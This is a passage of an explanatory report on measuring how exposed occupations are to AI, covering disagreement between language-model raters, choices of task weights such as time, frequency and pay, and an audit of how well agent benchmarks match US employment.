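In 2023, raters had to imagine software that let a language model browse the web or work in a spreadsheet. Agents now do both, so Mouchel and colleagues' instructions treat browsing and ordinary office software as part of the basic system. Other tasks still need a connection to a firm's own databases, and no data can establish how much an unbuilt connection should count today. Researchers can at least publish results giving these tasks no credit and full credit, so that readers see the whole range.

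### One rubric, many raters

GPT-4's labels were never very reliable. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on 66% of work activities, and that small changes to the prompt altered GPT-4's ratings.

Newer models disagree even more sharply. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the Eloundou rubric and the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, reports that the models rated between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks as exposed. One model rated only 3% of occupations as high-risk, while another rated 51% as high-risk. Improvements in AI can't explain the 3.6-fold gap, because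 all three models came out in 2025.

The disagreement also affects research that uses the scores. When Yin and colleagues linked exposure to employment in US counties, one model's scores were associated with a statistically significant fall in employment, while another's were associated with a rise that was not statistically significant. A researcher who had used only one model would not have known that the result depended on the choice of model.

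The obvious way to reduce the effect of disagreement between raters is to average their scores. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. The share of jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The rankings of jobs were much more consistent, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, and averaging all nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96.

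This is hard to reconcile with Northwestern's account, in which the models' rankings "barely correlate". Several differences in set-up might explain the discrepancy. Henseke and colleagues gave the models a description of each occupational group, asked for probabilities instead of a single label, and required a time saving of only 25%. They also weighted all nine models' ratings by the same workers' answers about which activities matter, which probably makes the rankings more similar.

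A panel of AI raters needs models of different ages as well as models from different companies. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found a correlation of 0.68 between the job scores of two current models from different providers. The correlation between older and newer versions of the same model was lower, at 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova. The older models also scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average, which could reflect real progress in AI, a change in how models rate tasks, or both.

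Averaging ratings from a panel of models cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as overrating the exposure of tasks that involve a lot of writing. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect this kind of error. Yin and colleagues go further and call the whole approach circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Their objection seems right for absolute levels of exposure, but a mixed panel is probably good enough for a rough ranking of occupations.

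### Exposure to AI, or just office work?

Sudhanshu Rai argues that two of the most cited exposure scores largely capture how much of an occupation's work is cognitive, which economists could already measure. The two are the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans built using crowd workers' ratings of how closely ten AI applications relate to 52 O*NET abilities. Rai does not find the same problem in Michael Webb's score, which matches the wording of AI patents to task statements.

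Language models work mainly with text, so any sensible exposure score will rate paralegals above roofers. This becomes a problem when researchers use the score to explain what happened to jobs after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Other changes that affected office work at the same time, such as higher interest rates or a retreat from remote working, can then look like effects of AI.

Henseke and colleagues encountered this problem with British job adverts. Using any of the nine raters' exposure ratings, adverts fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. When the researchers controlled for how easily people can do each job from home, the association between exposure and adverts became significantly positive for seven raters and was small and negative for the other two.

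The 2023 labels also help little in choosing among office tasks. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had scored 0.5 or 1 and checked whether the higher scores went to tasks that people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a random pair of one task with recorded use and one without, the task with recorded use had the higher score 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Their new models reached between 64% and 67%.

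### Old scores in new studies

Lund and colleagues trace the 2023 scores through studies by universities, governments and AI companies, some as recent as 2026. Official US projections have used them too. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics used AIOE to look for the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect, and later updated those scores with Eloundou and colleagues' work. In August 2026 the agency published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to the trade news site TechInformed, the agency warns that the categories do not distinguish automation from help for workers and should not be read as forecasts of employment, wages or replacement.

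Old exposure scores are useful for studying hiring after 2022, because that research needs a measure that the hiring itself could not have influenced, and labels from early 2023 come close to that. However, those labels are badly out of date as a description of what AI can do now.

Some scores change substantially in the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index fitted to usage data. Market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Progress in AI can't be the whole explanation, since court reporting has not become harder for computers. The new instructions require the models to label each task by its most time-consuming part, which for a court reporter is presumably attending the hearing.

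### Ratings based on evidence

An earlier paper by the same team, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), argues that raters should have to consult evidence. For each task, a search system retrieves news reports and research abstracts about AI in that kind of work, and a language model reads them before choosing a label. Raising the model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without these passages, but fewer than 1.6% with them. When labels chosen with and without the passages differed, both human annotators and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases.

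The stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that reads the same few passages each time will tend to give the same answer whether or not it is right. In the team's November paper, adding the passages, facts about the workplace and instructions to break the task into parts lowered the number of workers with exposure scores above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. These additions did not make the scores better at identifying the tasks people use Claude for. The paper also does not count the team's preference comparisons from development as evidence, because the team had curated the examples. Nobody outside the project has validated the labels, and it is still unknown whether the additions make the exposure estimates more accurate.

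News coverage also favours offices. A low score for a roofer may only mean that few journalists have written about AI and roofing.

### Asking workers

Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed about 1,500 workers for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The workers rated how much they would like AI to take over tasks they do, and AI experts separately rated how far current agents could do them. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 O*NET tasks in 104 occupations. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks.

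This adds information that no language model can supply, and it may help predict where staff will welcome or resist an agent. It is weak evidence of how well an agent performs, because the capability ratings are again opinions, and experts in early 2025 were judging much weaker agents than today's. The database also has only about eight tasks per occupation, compared with roughly 20 in O*NET.

O*NET may soon have its own scores for AI's impact. Putka and colleagues recommend 16 indices in four groups: task performance, contextual performance, overall job performance, and the things that determine performance, such as skills. They want O*NET to depend as little as possible on outside data that might be discontinued, which makes it hard to base a permanent index on AI companies' usage logs.

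### Counting what people use AI for

Those logs have an obvious attraction, because they record what people really do with AI. Anthropic (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, combines its own usage data with O*NET's task lists and the Eloundou scores. It calls the resulting measure for each task *penetration*:

penetration = [at least 100 recorded work uses] × [Eloundou score of at least 0.5] × α

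Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The factor α ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude.

Suppose Anthropic records 5,000 work uses for the task of tracing discrepancies, and α is 0.9. The task's penetration is 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if GPT-4 labelled it E2 in 2023, but 1 × 0 × 0.9 = 0 if GPT-4 labelled it E0. The middle bracket presumably guards against conversations matched to the wrong task, but it also prevents any amount of recorded use from overriding a mistaken E0 label.

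Checking the Eloundou labels against penetration therefore partly checks them against themselves. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly argues that a hybrid score of this kind cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the version of their index that they fitted to penetration. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had any penetration, so the fitting favored whichever models gave the lowest scores.

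Even without the Eloundou bracket, the logs would not be representative, because one company's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that changing only the platform behind the scores altered the estimated link between AI and employment by a factor of 1.9. Scores from a single company's consumer and business channels produced estimates in opposite directions.

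In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative national sample of US workers about how they use generative AI in their jobs. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI. The researchers also found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities found in many occupations, which makes these measures a poor guide to any one job.

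Another Anthropic study, by Appel and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a benchmark because it estimates how often Claude succeeds at each task and weights the results by time. But people choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, and they are unlikely to keep bringing the ones it gets wrong, so the success rate in those conversations may well be higher than on a representative sample of the job's tasks.

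### Do the scores predict employment?

Many of these faults would matter less if exposure scores did predict what happens to jobs. The strongest positive result comes from Dominski and Lee (2025), who used newer models to score occupations and compared US employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Lund and colleagues report that, in this study, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and 0.31 fewer hours a week in people's main jobs. The employment figure is too large to be a believable effect of AI. Even at the lower estimate, an occupation 50 points more exposed than another would have lost 28 percentage points of employment relative to it in two years, and a drop that large would be hard to miss.

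Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that individual exposure scores often correlate weakly or negatively with one another, and that none predicts unemployment risk well alone. Combining five sets of scores explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region could explain. However, the researchers gave more weight to the most informative scores, so the combination still needs to be tested on later data.

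In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen relative to pay in less exposed ones. The decline was about 2% across the middle half of the exposure range and appeared with all nine raters' exposure scores, but it began before ChatGPT was released. They also cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who attributed the fall in early-career hiring to the scope for remote work, which overlaps heavily with exposure to AI.

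Exposure measures perform worse at industry level. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* tested six, including one built from about two million Claude conversations, and none predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022.

Exposure scores capture real differences between occupations, and some of those differences correlate with changes in pay and employment. Nobody has yet shown that any score can predict the part of those changes that AI causes.

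### What a benchmark can add

An exposure label is a judgement that AI could speed up a task, and an evaluator can test it. The success rate alone isn't enough, because the label is about time. Suppose a task normally takes t minutes, checking the agent's work takes c minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the worker redoes every failure from scratch. The average time with AI is then c + (1 − p)t, so the time halves only if

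c/t + (1 − p) ≤ ½.

The clerk takes 12 minutes to write a reminder letter and three to check one, so the agent has to get at least 75% of the letters right to halve the clerk's time. It gets 90% right, so the letters pass this test. Discrepancies fail it however quick they are to check, because the agent solves only 30% of them and the clerk has to redo the rest.

The formula undervalues an agent whose failed attempts are still useful. An agent that can't resolve a discrepancy but narrows it down to three invoices might still save the clerk an hour. To test exposure, an evaluator therefore needs to time people working with and without the agent, as well as grade the agent's own answers. Tasks on which the raters disagree are a sensible place to start. Mouchel and colleagues propose having people with experience of the job label a random sample of these tasks.

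A benchmark that tests agents on real assignments but takes its task list from O*NET still inherits the list's vague and outdated statements, its lack of hours, and its omissions. Lund and colleagues note, for example, that O*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into training AI. The list also leaves out the connections between tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks doesn't validly represent how people do most of their work. The results of Yin and colleagues' models differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work, which may be where a list of separate tasks leaves out the most.

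Benchmark makers can also build the raters' judgements into their benchmarks without meaning to. Because *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tested only tasks that had passed GPT-4's screening, its results cannot show whether GPT-4 was wrong to reject the others. An evaluator who tests only "highly exposed" occupations has the same problem and must also choose a value for the half credit. With GPT-4's 2023 labels and a cutoff of 0.5, that choice alone changes the target population from 5.5 million workers to 74.1 million.

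## Should tasks count by time, frequency, importance or pay?

Like the half credit, the weight given to each task is a choice that changes an occupation's exposure score without any new fact about AI. Eloundou and colleagues counted a core task twice as much as a supplemental one. By that weighting, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up 16% of the therapist's time. Benchmark makers must also choose how to weight tasks when they combine an agent's results into one score.

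### The weights in use

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list the task weights from ten earlier studies, only two of which used the same ones. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) weighted tasks by O*NET's importance ratings. Felten and colleagues multiplied importance by a measure of their own, Webb averaged importance, frequency and relevance, and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) multiplied frequency by importance. Martin and Monahan (2022), who studied how much working time in Britain goes to environmental tasks, multiplied frequency by time weights they assigned themselves. Other researchers give every task the same weight.

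Many economists would rather weight tasks by time, but they use O*NET's ratings because it doesn't record how long tasks take. Importance ratings are a poor substitute for time. Barbers rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they surely spend far more of the day cutting hair.

### One clerk, seven scores

Suppose the accounts clerk has a fourth task. About six times a year, a supplier sends new bank details, and the clerk phones to check that they are genuine. The whole example, including the importance ratings, is hypothetical.

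| Task | Times a year | Minutes each time | Importance (1–5) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters | 1,040 | 12 | 3 | 90% |
| Cash report | 52 | 240 | 4 | 90% |
| Tracing discrepancies | 1,040 | 96 | 4 | 30% |
| Checking new bank details | 6 | 20 | 5 | 50% |

The bank check counts as supplemental because few clerks do it. The other three tasks are core. The agent's overall score depends on the weights as follows.

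| Weight | Share given to discrepancies | Share given to bank checks | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| Core 1, supplemental 0.5 | 29% | 14% | 67% |
| Importance | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| O*NET frequency code (1–7) | 35% | 12% | 64% |
| Times a year | 49% | 0.3% | 61% |
| Times a year × importance | 55% | 0.4% | 57% |
| Time | 80% | 0.1% | 42% |

Every hour of this clerk's work costs the same, so weighting by pay also gives 42%.

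Six of the seven scores lie between 57% and 67%. All six are far too high as estimates of how much of the clerk's time the agent could handle, because their weights don't reflect that a discrepancy takes eight times as long as a letter. Somebody who tried only those six might wrongly conclude that the choice of weights hardly matters.

Another advantage of time weights is that they don't depend on how O*NET's writers divided up the job. If the list split its statement on discrepancies into one for the bank and one for suppliers, the equal-weight score would drop from 65% to 58%, although the clerk's week had not changed. The time-weighted score would stay at 42%, because the two statements would share the same 32 hours.

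### The trap in the frequency codes

O*NET codes its seven frequency answers from 1 to 7. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts each answer into a number of occasions a year instead of treating the codes as amounts.

| Code | Answer | Occasions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly or less | 1 |
| 2 | More than yearly | 4 |
| 3 | More than monthly | 24 |
| 4 | More than weekly | 104 |
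| 5 | Daily | 260 |
| 6 | Several times daily | 780 |
| 7 | Hourly or more | 2,080 |

The top frequency code is seven times the bottom one but stands for 2,080 times as many occasions a year. Averaging codes across workers causes a similar error. If half the workers in an occupation do a task hourly and the other half do it once a year, the average code is 4, which stands for 104 occasions a year, but the actual average is about 1,040.

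The conversion therefore has to come before the averaging. O*NET asks about frequency only if a worker does the task at all, so the result also needs multiplying by relevance:

expected occasions a year = relevance × sum over the seven answers of (share of workers giving the answer × occasions a year for that answer)

If 60% of clerks do a task and all of them do it daily, the expected count is 0.6 × 260 = 156.

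These counts are still rough. The clerk writes 1,040 letters a year, but "several times daily" converts to 780 in Bouquet and Sheffi's scheme, which assumes three occasions a day, and to about 520 in that of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which assumes two. Bouquet and Sheffi also tried two other conversions. One narrowed the range from 2,080:1 to 100:1, and the original task shares still explained 97% of the variation in the new ones. The other assumed a 365-day working year and raised the counts for weekly and monthly tasks more than the rest, and the original shares then explained only 67% of the variation. Tasks stayed in much the same order under all three conversions, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

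One can also use frequencies to drop tasks from a list instead of weighting them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that this requires deciding which answers count as frequent and how many workers have to give them. If the standard is "several times daily", a task that 60% of workers do that often stays on the list with a 50% threshold but is dropped with a 65% one.

### Shares from frequency alone

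Bouquet and Sheffi calculate a task's share of a job by dividing its expected count by the total for all the occupation's tasks. For farm labour contractors, who hire and supervise crews for farms, supervising workers accounts for 24%, paying wages 17%, handing out tools 7%, and directing and transporting workers to the fields 6%. These are shares of time only if every task takes equally long each time, and a drive to the fields presumably takes longer than handing out tools. The shares are also uncertain because they rely on survey data. The standard error for paying wages is 7.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 32%.

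Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption that all tasks take equally long by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that frequency matters more than duration because their frequency counts range from 1 to 2,080, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

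That limit seems too low for office work. The clerk's cash report takes 20 times as long as a letter, and both are ordinary tasks. The test also multiplies all non-routine tasks by the same number, so it doesn't cover the case that would cause the largest errors, in which the rarest tasks take the longest. Counting occasions gives the cash report 2% of the clerk's job instead of 10%, and letters 49% instead of 10%.

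Even rough shares can help an evaluator decide where to start. In Bouquet and Sheffi's sample of 8,491 tasks, which covers occupations with about 65% of US labour input, the largest 85 tasks account for 18% of the work and the largest 850 for 61%. A benchmark that tested those 850 well would cover more work than one that tested several thousand tasks chosen at random, as long as the equal-duration assumption doesn't distort the list too much.

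An earlier paper, *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016), used a linear program, which finds the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints, to choose how much each frequency answer should count in each job. Answers for more frequent tasks could never count less than answers for rarer ones, and related jobs had to have similar values. For judges, this gave 5.1% of the job to writing decisions and 2.7% to performing weddings, which would be about two hours and just over one hour of a 40-hour week.

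### Estimating how long each task takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add the missing quantity, the duration of a single instance:

time on a task per day = instances per day × hours per instance

They take the instances per day from O*NET's frequency answers, adjusted for the hours and weeks that people in each occupation work. They estimate durations with a language model, GPT-5.2. In early trials they asked it for hours directly, but the answers added up to more than the working week. They now ask it only which of two tasks takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks in the occupation. They discard ties, "can't tell" answers and answers to which the model gave a probability below 70%, then rank the tasks by the results of the remaining comparisons.

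A linear program then turns the ranking into hours. For each occupation, *f* is the known number of instances per day of a task, and the program looks for *w*, the hours per instance:

maximise: *w*(longest task) − *w*(shortest task)

subject to:

- the sum of *w* × *f* over all tasks = 7 hours
- *w*(task A) ≥ *w*(task B) + ε, whenever A ranks above B
- *w* ≥ 0 for every task

The small number ε keeps a minimum gap between adjacent tasks in the ranking. The seven hours are an eight-hour day minus one hour for breaks, commuting and work that O*NET doesn't list.

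The clerk's three original tasks show how strongly the gap affects the results. Each day the clerk writes four letters, traces four discrepancies and compiles a fifth of a cash report. A report takes the longest, followed by a discrepancy and then a letter. With a gap of six minutes, the program assigns zero minutes to each letter, six to each discrepancy, and all the remaining time to the cash report. Each report then takes 33 hours, and reports fill 94% of the day instead of 10%.

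A ranking of three tasks constrains the program far too little. A typical occupation has about 20 tasks, so the gaps add up and use more of the seven hours. In 64% of the 876 occupations, they used so much that no set of durations could satisfy every constraint. The researchers then removed ranking constraints, starting with the quickest task, until a solution existed. Without its constraints, a quick task can be assigned zero time, which leaves more for the longest task. The method may therefore give too little time to quick tasks that people do all day.

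The researchers also measured how much freedom remained by searching for solutions that differed as much as possible but still met the constraints. On average, the most different one they found was 1.5 hours away, measured as a straight-line distance across all the tasks in an occupation. This is equivalent to moving just over an hour a day from one task to another. They call this range both small and "non-negligible", and the second description seems fairer for a seven-hour day. However, their results on exposure to AI hardly changed when they replaced the objective with one that spreads time as evenly as possible.

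### Checking the ranking with workers

To test the durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited full-time workers from five occupations online. After checks on attention and consistency, 10 or 11 workers remained in each occupation. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own job, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking per occupation.

They compared this with the ranking in their own estimates using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A tau of 0.50 means both rankings put roughly three out of four pairs of tasks in the same order. Tau was 0.66 for human resources managers, 0.61 for secretaries, 0.58 for lawyers, 0.57 for software developers and 0.50 for customer service representatives. The last result narrowly missed statistical significance.

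Individual workers agreed with their own group's ranking about as well, with average taus from 0.46 to 0.67. The estimated ranking is therefore about as good as one more worker's opinion. But nobody timed any tasks, and a correct ranking doesn't show whether a cash report takes twice or 20 times as long as a letter. All five occupations are also mainly office work, so the check provides little evidence about roofers or nurses.

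### How well simpler weights track time

If these estimates are right, frequency alone is a poor guide to time. Ranking tasks by frequency correlated significantly with ranking them by time in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation among those 131 was −0.32. Ranking by importance correlated significantly with time in 504 occupations, with an average of 0.47 among them. Ranking by frequency multiplied by importance, for core tasks only, did so in 575, with an average of 0.61. The core and supplemental labels explained just 1.3% of the variation in time. Core tasks took an average of 0.38 hours a day and supplemental tasks 0.25, a ratio of about 1.5 rather than the 2 that Eloundou and colleagues assumed.

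This conflicts with Bouquet and Sheffi's view that frequency mainly determines a task's share of the job. Neither team measured working time. Bouquet and Sheffi assume away differences in duration, while the other method may push quick, frequent tasks towards zero. A negative relationship between frequency and time is hard to believe as a general rule, because dental hygienists clean teeth about six times a day and surely spend most of the day on it. Frequency is probably a worse guide to a task's share of the job than Bouquet and Sheffi assume, but a better one than the negative correlation suggests.

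### What time weights change

Weighting tasks by time lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. For forest and conservation workers, exposure falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time, because their exposed tasks are ones like keeping tallies of trees, while they spend most of the day cutting trees and driving machinery. For actuaries, it rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time. Many of their unexposed tasks involve dealing with people, such as testifying before public agencies, but they are estimated to spend most of their hours on analysis and calculating premiums.

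Weighting tasks by time also replaces 11 of the 25 occupations on the most-exposed list. Nine of the 11 that drop off are clerical or customer service jobs, including travel agents, telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks. The occupations added include actuaries, economists, statisticians and judicial law clerks.

An occupation can leave the top 25 even when its exposure score rises. The score for bookkeeping clerks rises from 76% to 80%, and they drop out only because other occupations rise further. The same happens to brokerage clerks, desktop publishers and information security engineers. A government that used the list to choose whom to retrain would drop bookkeepers even though their score had gone up.

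### Asking a model for the shares directly

For the Anthropic report *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) simply asked Claude what fraction of their time workers in each occupation spend on each task. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs, with smaller shares for testing, documentation and meetings.

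Estimating time shares with a language model is cheap and covers every task, but Tamkin and McCrory checked their estimates only for consistency between differently worded prompts. Their shares and those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a rank correlation of 0.55, and one set explains only 24% of the variation in the other. Both sets depend on language models, which may share some of the same mistakes, so even this agreement could overstate how accurate the estimates are.

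In their May 2026 paper, Mouchel and colleagues object that weights of this kind add "another layer of opaque model judgment", and they use Bouquet and Sheffi's shares instead. Those shares come from workers' answers, but they also rest on the assumption that all tasks take equally long. For many jobs, this assumption may be further from the truth than a language model's guess.

Time weights also go out of date when people start using AI. The clerk's letters take four hours a week without the agent and 84 minutes with it, including checking and rewriting, so their share of the week falls from 10% to under 4%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that Tamkin and McCrory use the mix of tasks from before AI. In one of METR's hypothetical cases, three ways of measuring the productivity gain give 67%, 124% and 200%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise tell the model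 to assume that workers have no generative AI. Weights from before AI are right for estimating how much of the old job an agent could take over, but wrong for describing how people who already use AI spend their day.

### Matching the weight to the question

Time is the right weight for estimating hours of labour saved, which is what most people want to know when they ask how much of a job AI can do. If the result covers several occupations, the evaluator also has to multiply the time spent on each task by the number of people in the occupation.

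Pay is a better weight for economic value. Suppose a firm employs eight clerks at $25 an hour and two actuaries at $75, and an agent can do the work that fills 42% of the clerks' time and 80% of the actuaries'. That work accounts for 50% of the firm's hours but 58% of its wage bill. Bouquet and Sheffi find the same kind of gap across the US economy. Under GPT-4's 2023 labels, tasks that AI could speed up only with added software make up 42% of labour input and 51% of the wage bill, while unexposed tasks make up 43% of labour input and 34% of the wage bill.

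Tamkin and McCrory weighted tasks by time and pay, multiplying each task's share of time by the occupation's share of all US wages. They estimated that the AI models of 2025 could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade if everyone adopted them. One weakness is that their method values every hour in an occupation at the same wage, so a surgeon's paperwork counts at a surgeon's pay even though the hospital could pay someone else much less to do it.

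Weighting tasks by frequency makes sense when each occurrence matters equally. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will get a wrong answer should count calls, however long they last. Weighting all tasks equally is fine for a developer who is looking for an agent's weak spots and doesn't plan to draw conclusions about the job as a whole.

None of these weights is suitable for measuring safety. The clerk spends two hours a year checking new bank details, so the task gets 0.1% of the time-weighted score. If the agent failed every check instead of half of them, its score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. But if one of the six requests each year is a $50,000 fraud, an agent that misses half of such frauds costs the firm an average of $25,000 a year. If each bad reminder letter costs $20 in apologies and lost goodwill, the 104 bad letters cost $2,080. Failed bank checks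 therefore cost the firm 12 times as much as bad letters, although the checks take about a hundredth of the time.

Multiplying frequency by importance doesn't solve this, because importance runs only from 1 to 5, while a missed fraud costs 2,500 times as much as a bad letter. The importance scale compresses differences in harm just as the frequency codes compress differences in counts. Weighting by importance alone gives the bank checks 31% of the score, so they still affect the result, but a worker may rate a task as important because it is central to the job and not because mistakes are dangerous. O*NET collects ratings of how serious mistakes are, but only for each occupation as a whole.

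An evaluator who cares about safety needs people who know the job to estimate how much harm a failure on each task would cause. The evaluator should also report results separately for the tasks where failure would be most harmful, because in an average, high scores on writing letters can offset missed frauds.

Readers of many benchmarks will have all of these questions. Mouchel and colleagues recommend in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that anyone who publishes an exposure index for policy state choices like these and show the results under the alternatives. Benchmark makers can do this with almost no extra work, because they can reweight the same test results without running the agent again.

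### What no weight can fix

All of these schemes divide 100% of a job among the tasks on a list. If the list leaves out the clerk's phone calls, which take eight hours of a 40-hour week, every other task's share of time rises by a quarter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside one hour a day in every occupation for breaks and unlisted work combined, which is probably too little for jobs with a lot of informal coordination. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that O*NET's lists don't cover everything people do at work and that new tasks appear on them late.

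Some tasks on the list have no usable ratings. Bouquet and Sheffi could use 12,495 (71%) of the 17,639 occupation-task pairs in O*NET's ratings file, partly because they needed answers from workers and many occupations have answers only from experts. Any scheme that relies on the ratings leaves out tasks with no ratings at all, such as invoice processing by accountants, however many hours workers spend on them.

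## How closely do existing agent benchmarks match the labour market?

Reweighting helps only with work that a benchmark already tests. To see which work benchmarks cover, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with US employment and pay in March 2026. Programming dominates the benchmarks, although the size of the imbalance depends a lot on how one counts.

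### How the audit works

The audit includes benchmarks that put an agent in an interactive setting, such as a browser or desktop, and have at least some tasks related to real work. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks using two category trees built from O*NET.

The *domain* tree classifies work by occupation. Its 23 job families, such as legal work and management, divide into occupations and then into O*NET tasks. The *skill* tree classifies work by what the worker does, whatever the job. Its four broad categories (information input, mental processes, work output, and interacting with others) divide into nine subcategories and then into 41 activities, such as "getting information".

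GPT-5 read the instructions for each benchmark task and listed every branch of the two trees that the task belonged to. For example, a request to check how a company has categorised its expenses belongs to both business and financial operations and office support. The researchers then calculated

coverage = branches reached by at least one task / all branches in the tree

To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when coverage grew by less than 0.1. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 mapped 91.2% of them to a valid place in the domain tree and 95.5% to one in the skill tree.

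Two people checked GPT-5's mappings for 90 tasks and agreed with 90.9% of the domain mappings and 89.3% of the skill mappings. With so few tasks, the true agreement on domains could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The paper's appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The students graded GPT-5's answers instead of mapping the tasks themselves, which probably raised the agreement because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown.

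### Where the tasks are

GPT-5 gave the sampled tasks 19,179 job-family labels, nearly two per task. The newsletter article *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* lists the counts for three families. The table compares these counts with the 155.5 million US jobs in the official wage statistics.

| Job family | Labels | Share of labels | Workers (millions) | Share of US jobs | Total pay ($ billion) |
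|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 45% | 5.2 | 3% | 564 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 17% | 18.2 | 12% | 870 |
| Management | 676 | 3.5% | 11.0 | 7% | 1,326 |

Wang and colleagues put management at 1.4% of the labels, which would be about 270. Whichever count is right, management's share of the labels is much smaller than its share of jobs. The combined earnings of management workers are also more than twice those of workers in computer and mathematical occupations.

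The researchers put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of employment, and state on their project website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that the other 92.4% lies elsewhere. However, the 5.2 million workers in this field hold only 3.3% of US jobs. The 7.6% may be a share of a smaller total, such as digital work. Benchmarks overrepresent computing about sixfold based on the researchers' figure, and more than thirteenfold based on the official job total.

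*AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, The Decoder's news report on the audit, said the benchmarks ignore 92% of the US labour market. That is an overstatement, because more than half of the labels are for other job families, and office support has a larger share of the labels than of the jobs.

The clearest gaps are in work that people mostly do on computers but that benchmarks rarely include. The audit classifies 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering work, and 70% of legal work as digital. Architecture and engineering get 0.7% of the labels, and legal work gets 0.3%, or about 60. That is too few to draw many conclusions about a field that includes both courtroom lawyers and title examiners, although even a representative benchmark would have few legal tasks because few people work in law.

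The benchmarks concentrate on two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers." According to The Decoder, 6,840 benchmark tasks involve working with computers, while none involve guiding subordinates or developing teams. Few tasks involve interacting with other people. Many are also narrow, with 27.0% requiring only one skill.

The shortage of interpersonal tasks may make agents look better than they are. Wang and colleagues examined recorded runs from the benchmarks and found that agents did worse at finding information and coordinating with others than at self-contained mental work, even when the tasks were simple. These runs predate today's best models, but if the weakness persists, adding more information-finding and coordination tasks to the benchmarks would lower the average score.

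### What coverage doesn't measure

Together, the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skill tree, which corresponds to 35 of the 41 activities, but only 56.5% of the domain tree, or 13 job families. A job family counts as covered if the benchmarks include at least one task from it.

By this measure, GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, covers 11 job families, as many as GDPval, which OpenAI designed to represent knowledge work across many fields. ColBench, a collection of automatically generated software tasks, covers ten, presumably because software always has some subject matter. This also made annotation harder, because annotators could reasonably assign "build a music recommendation system" to either media or computing.

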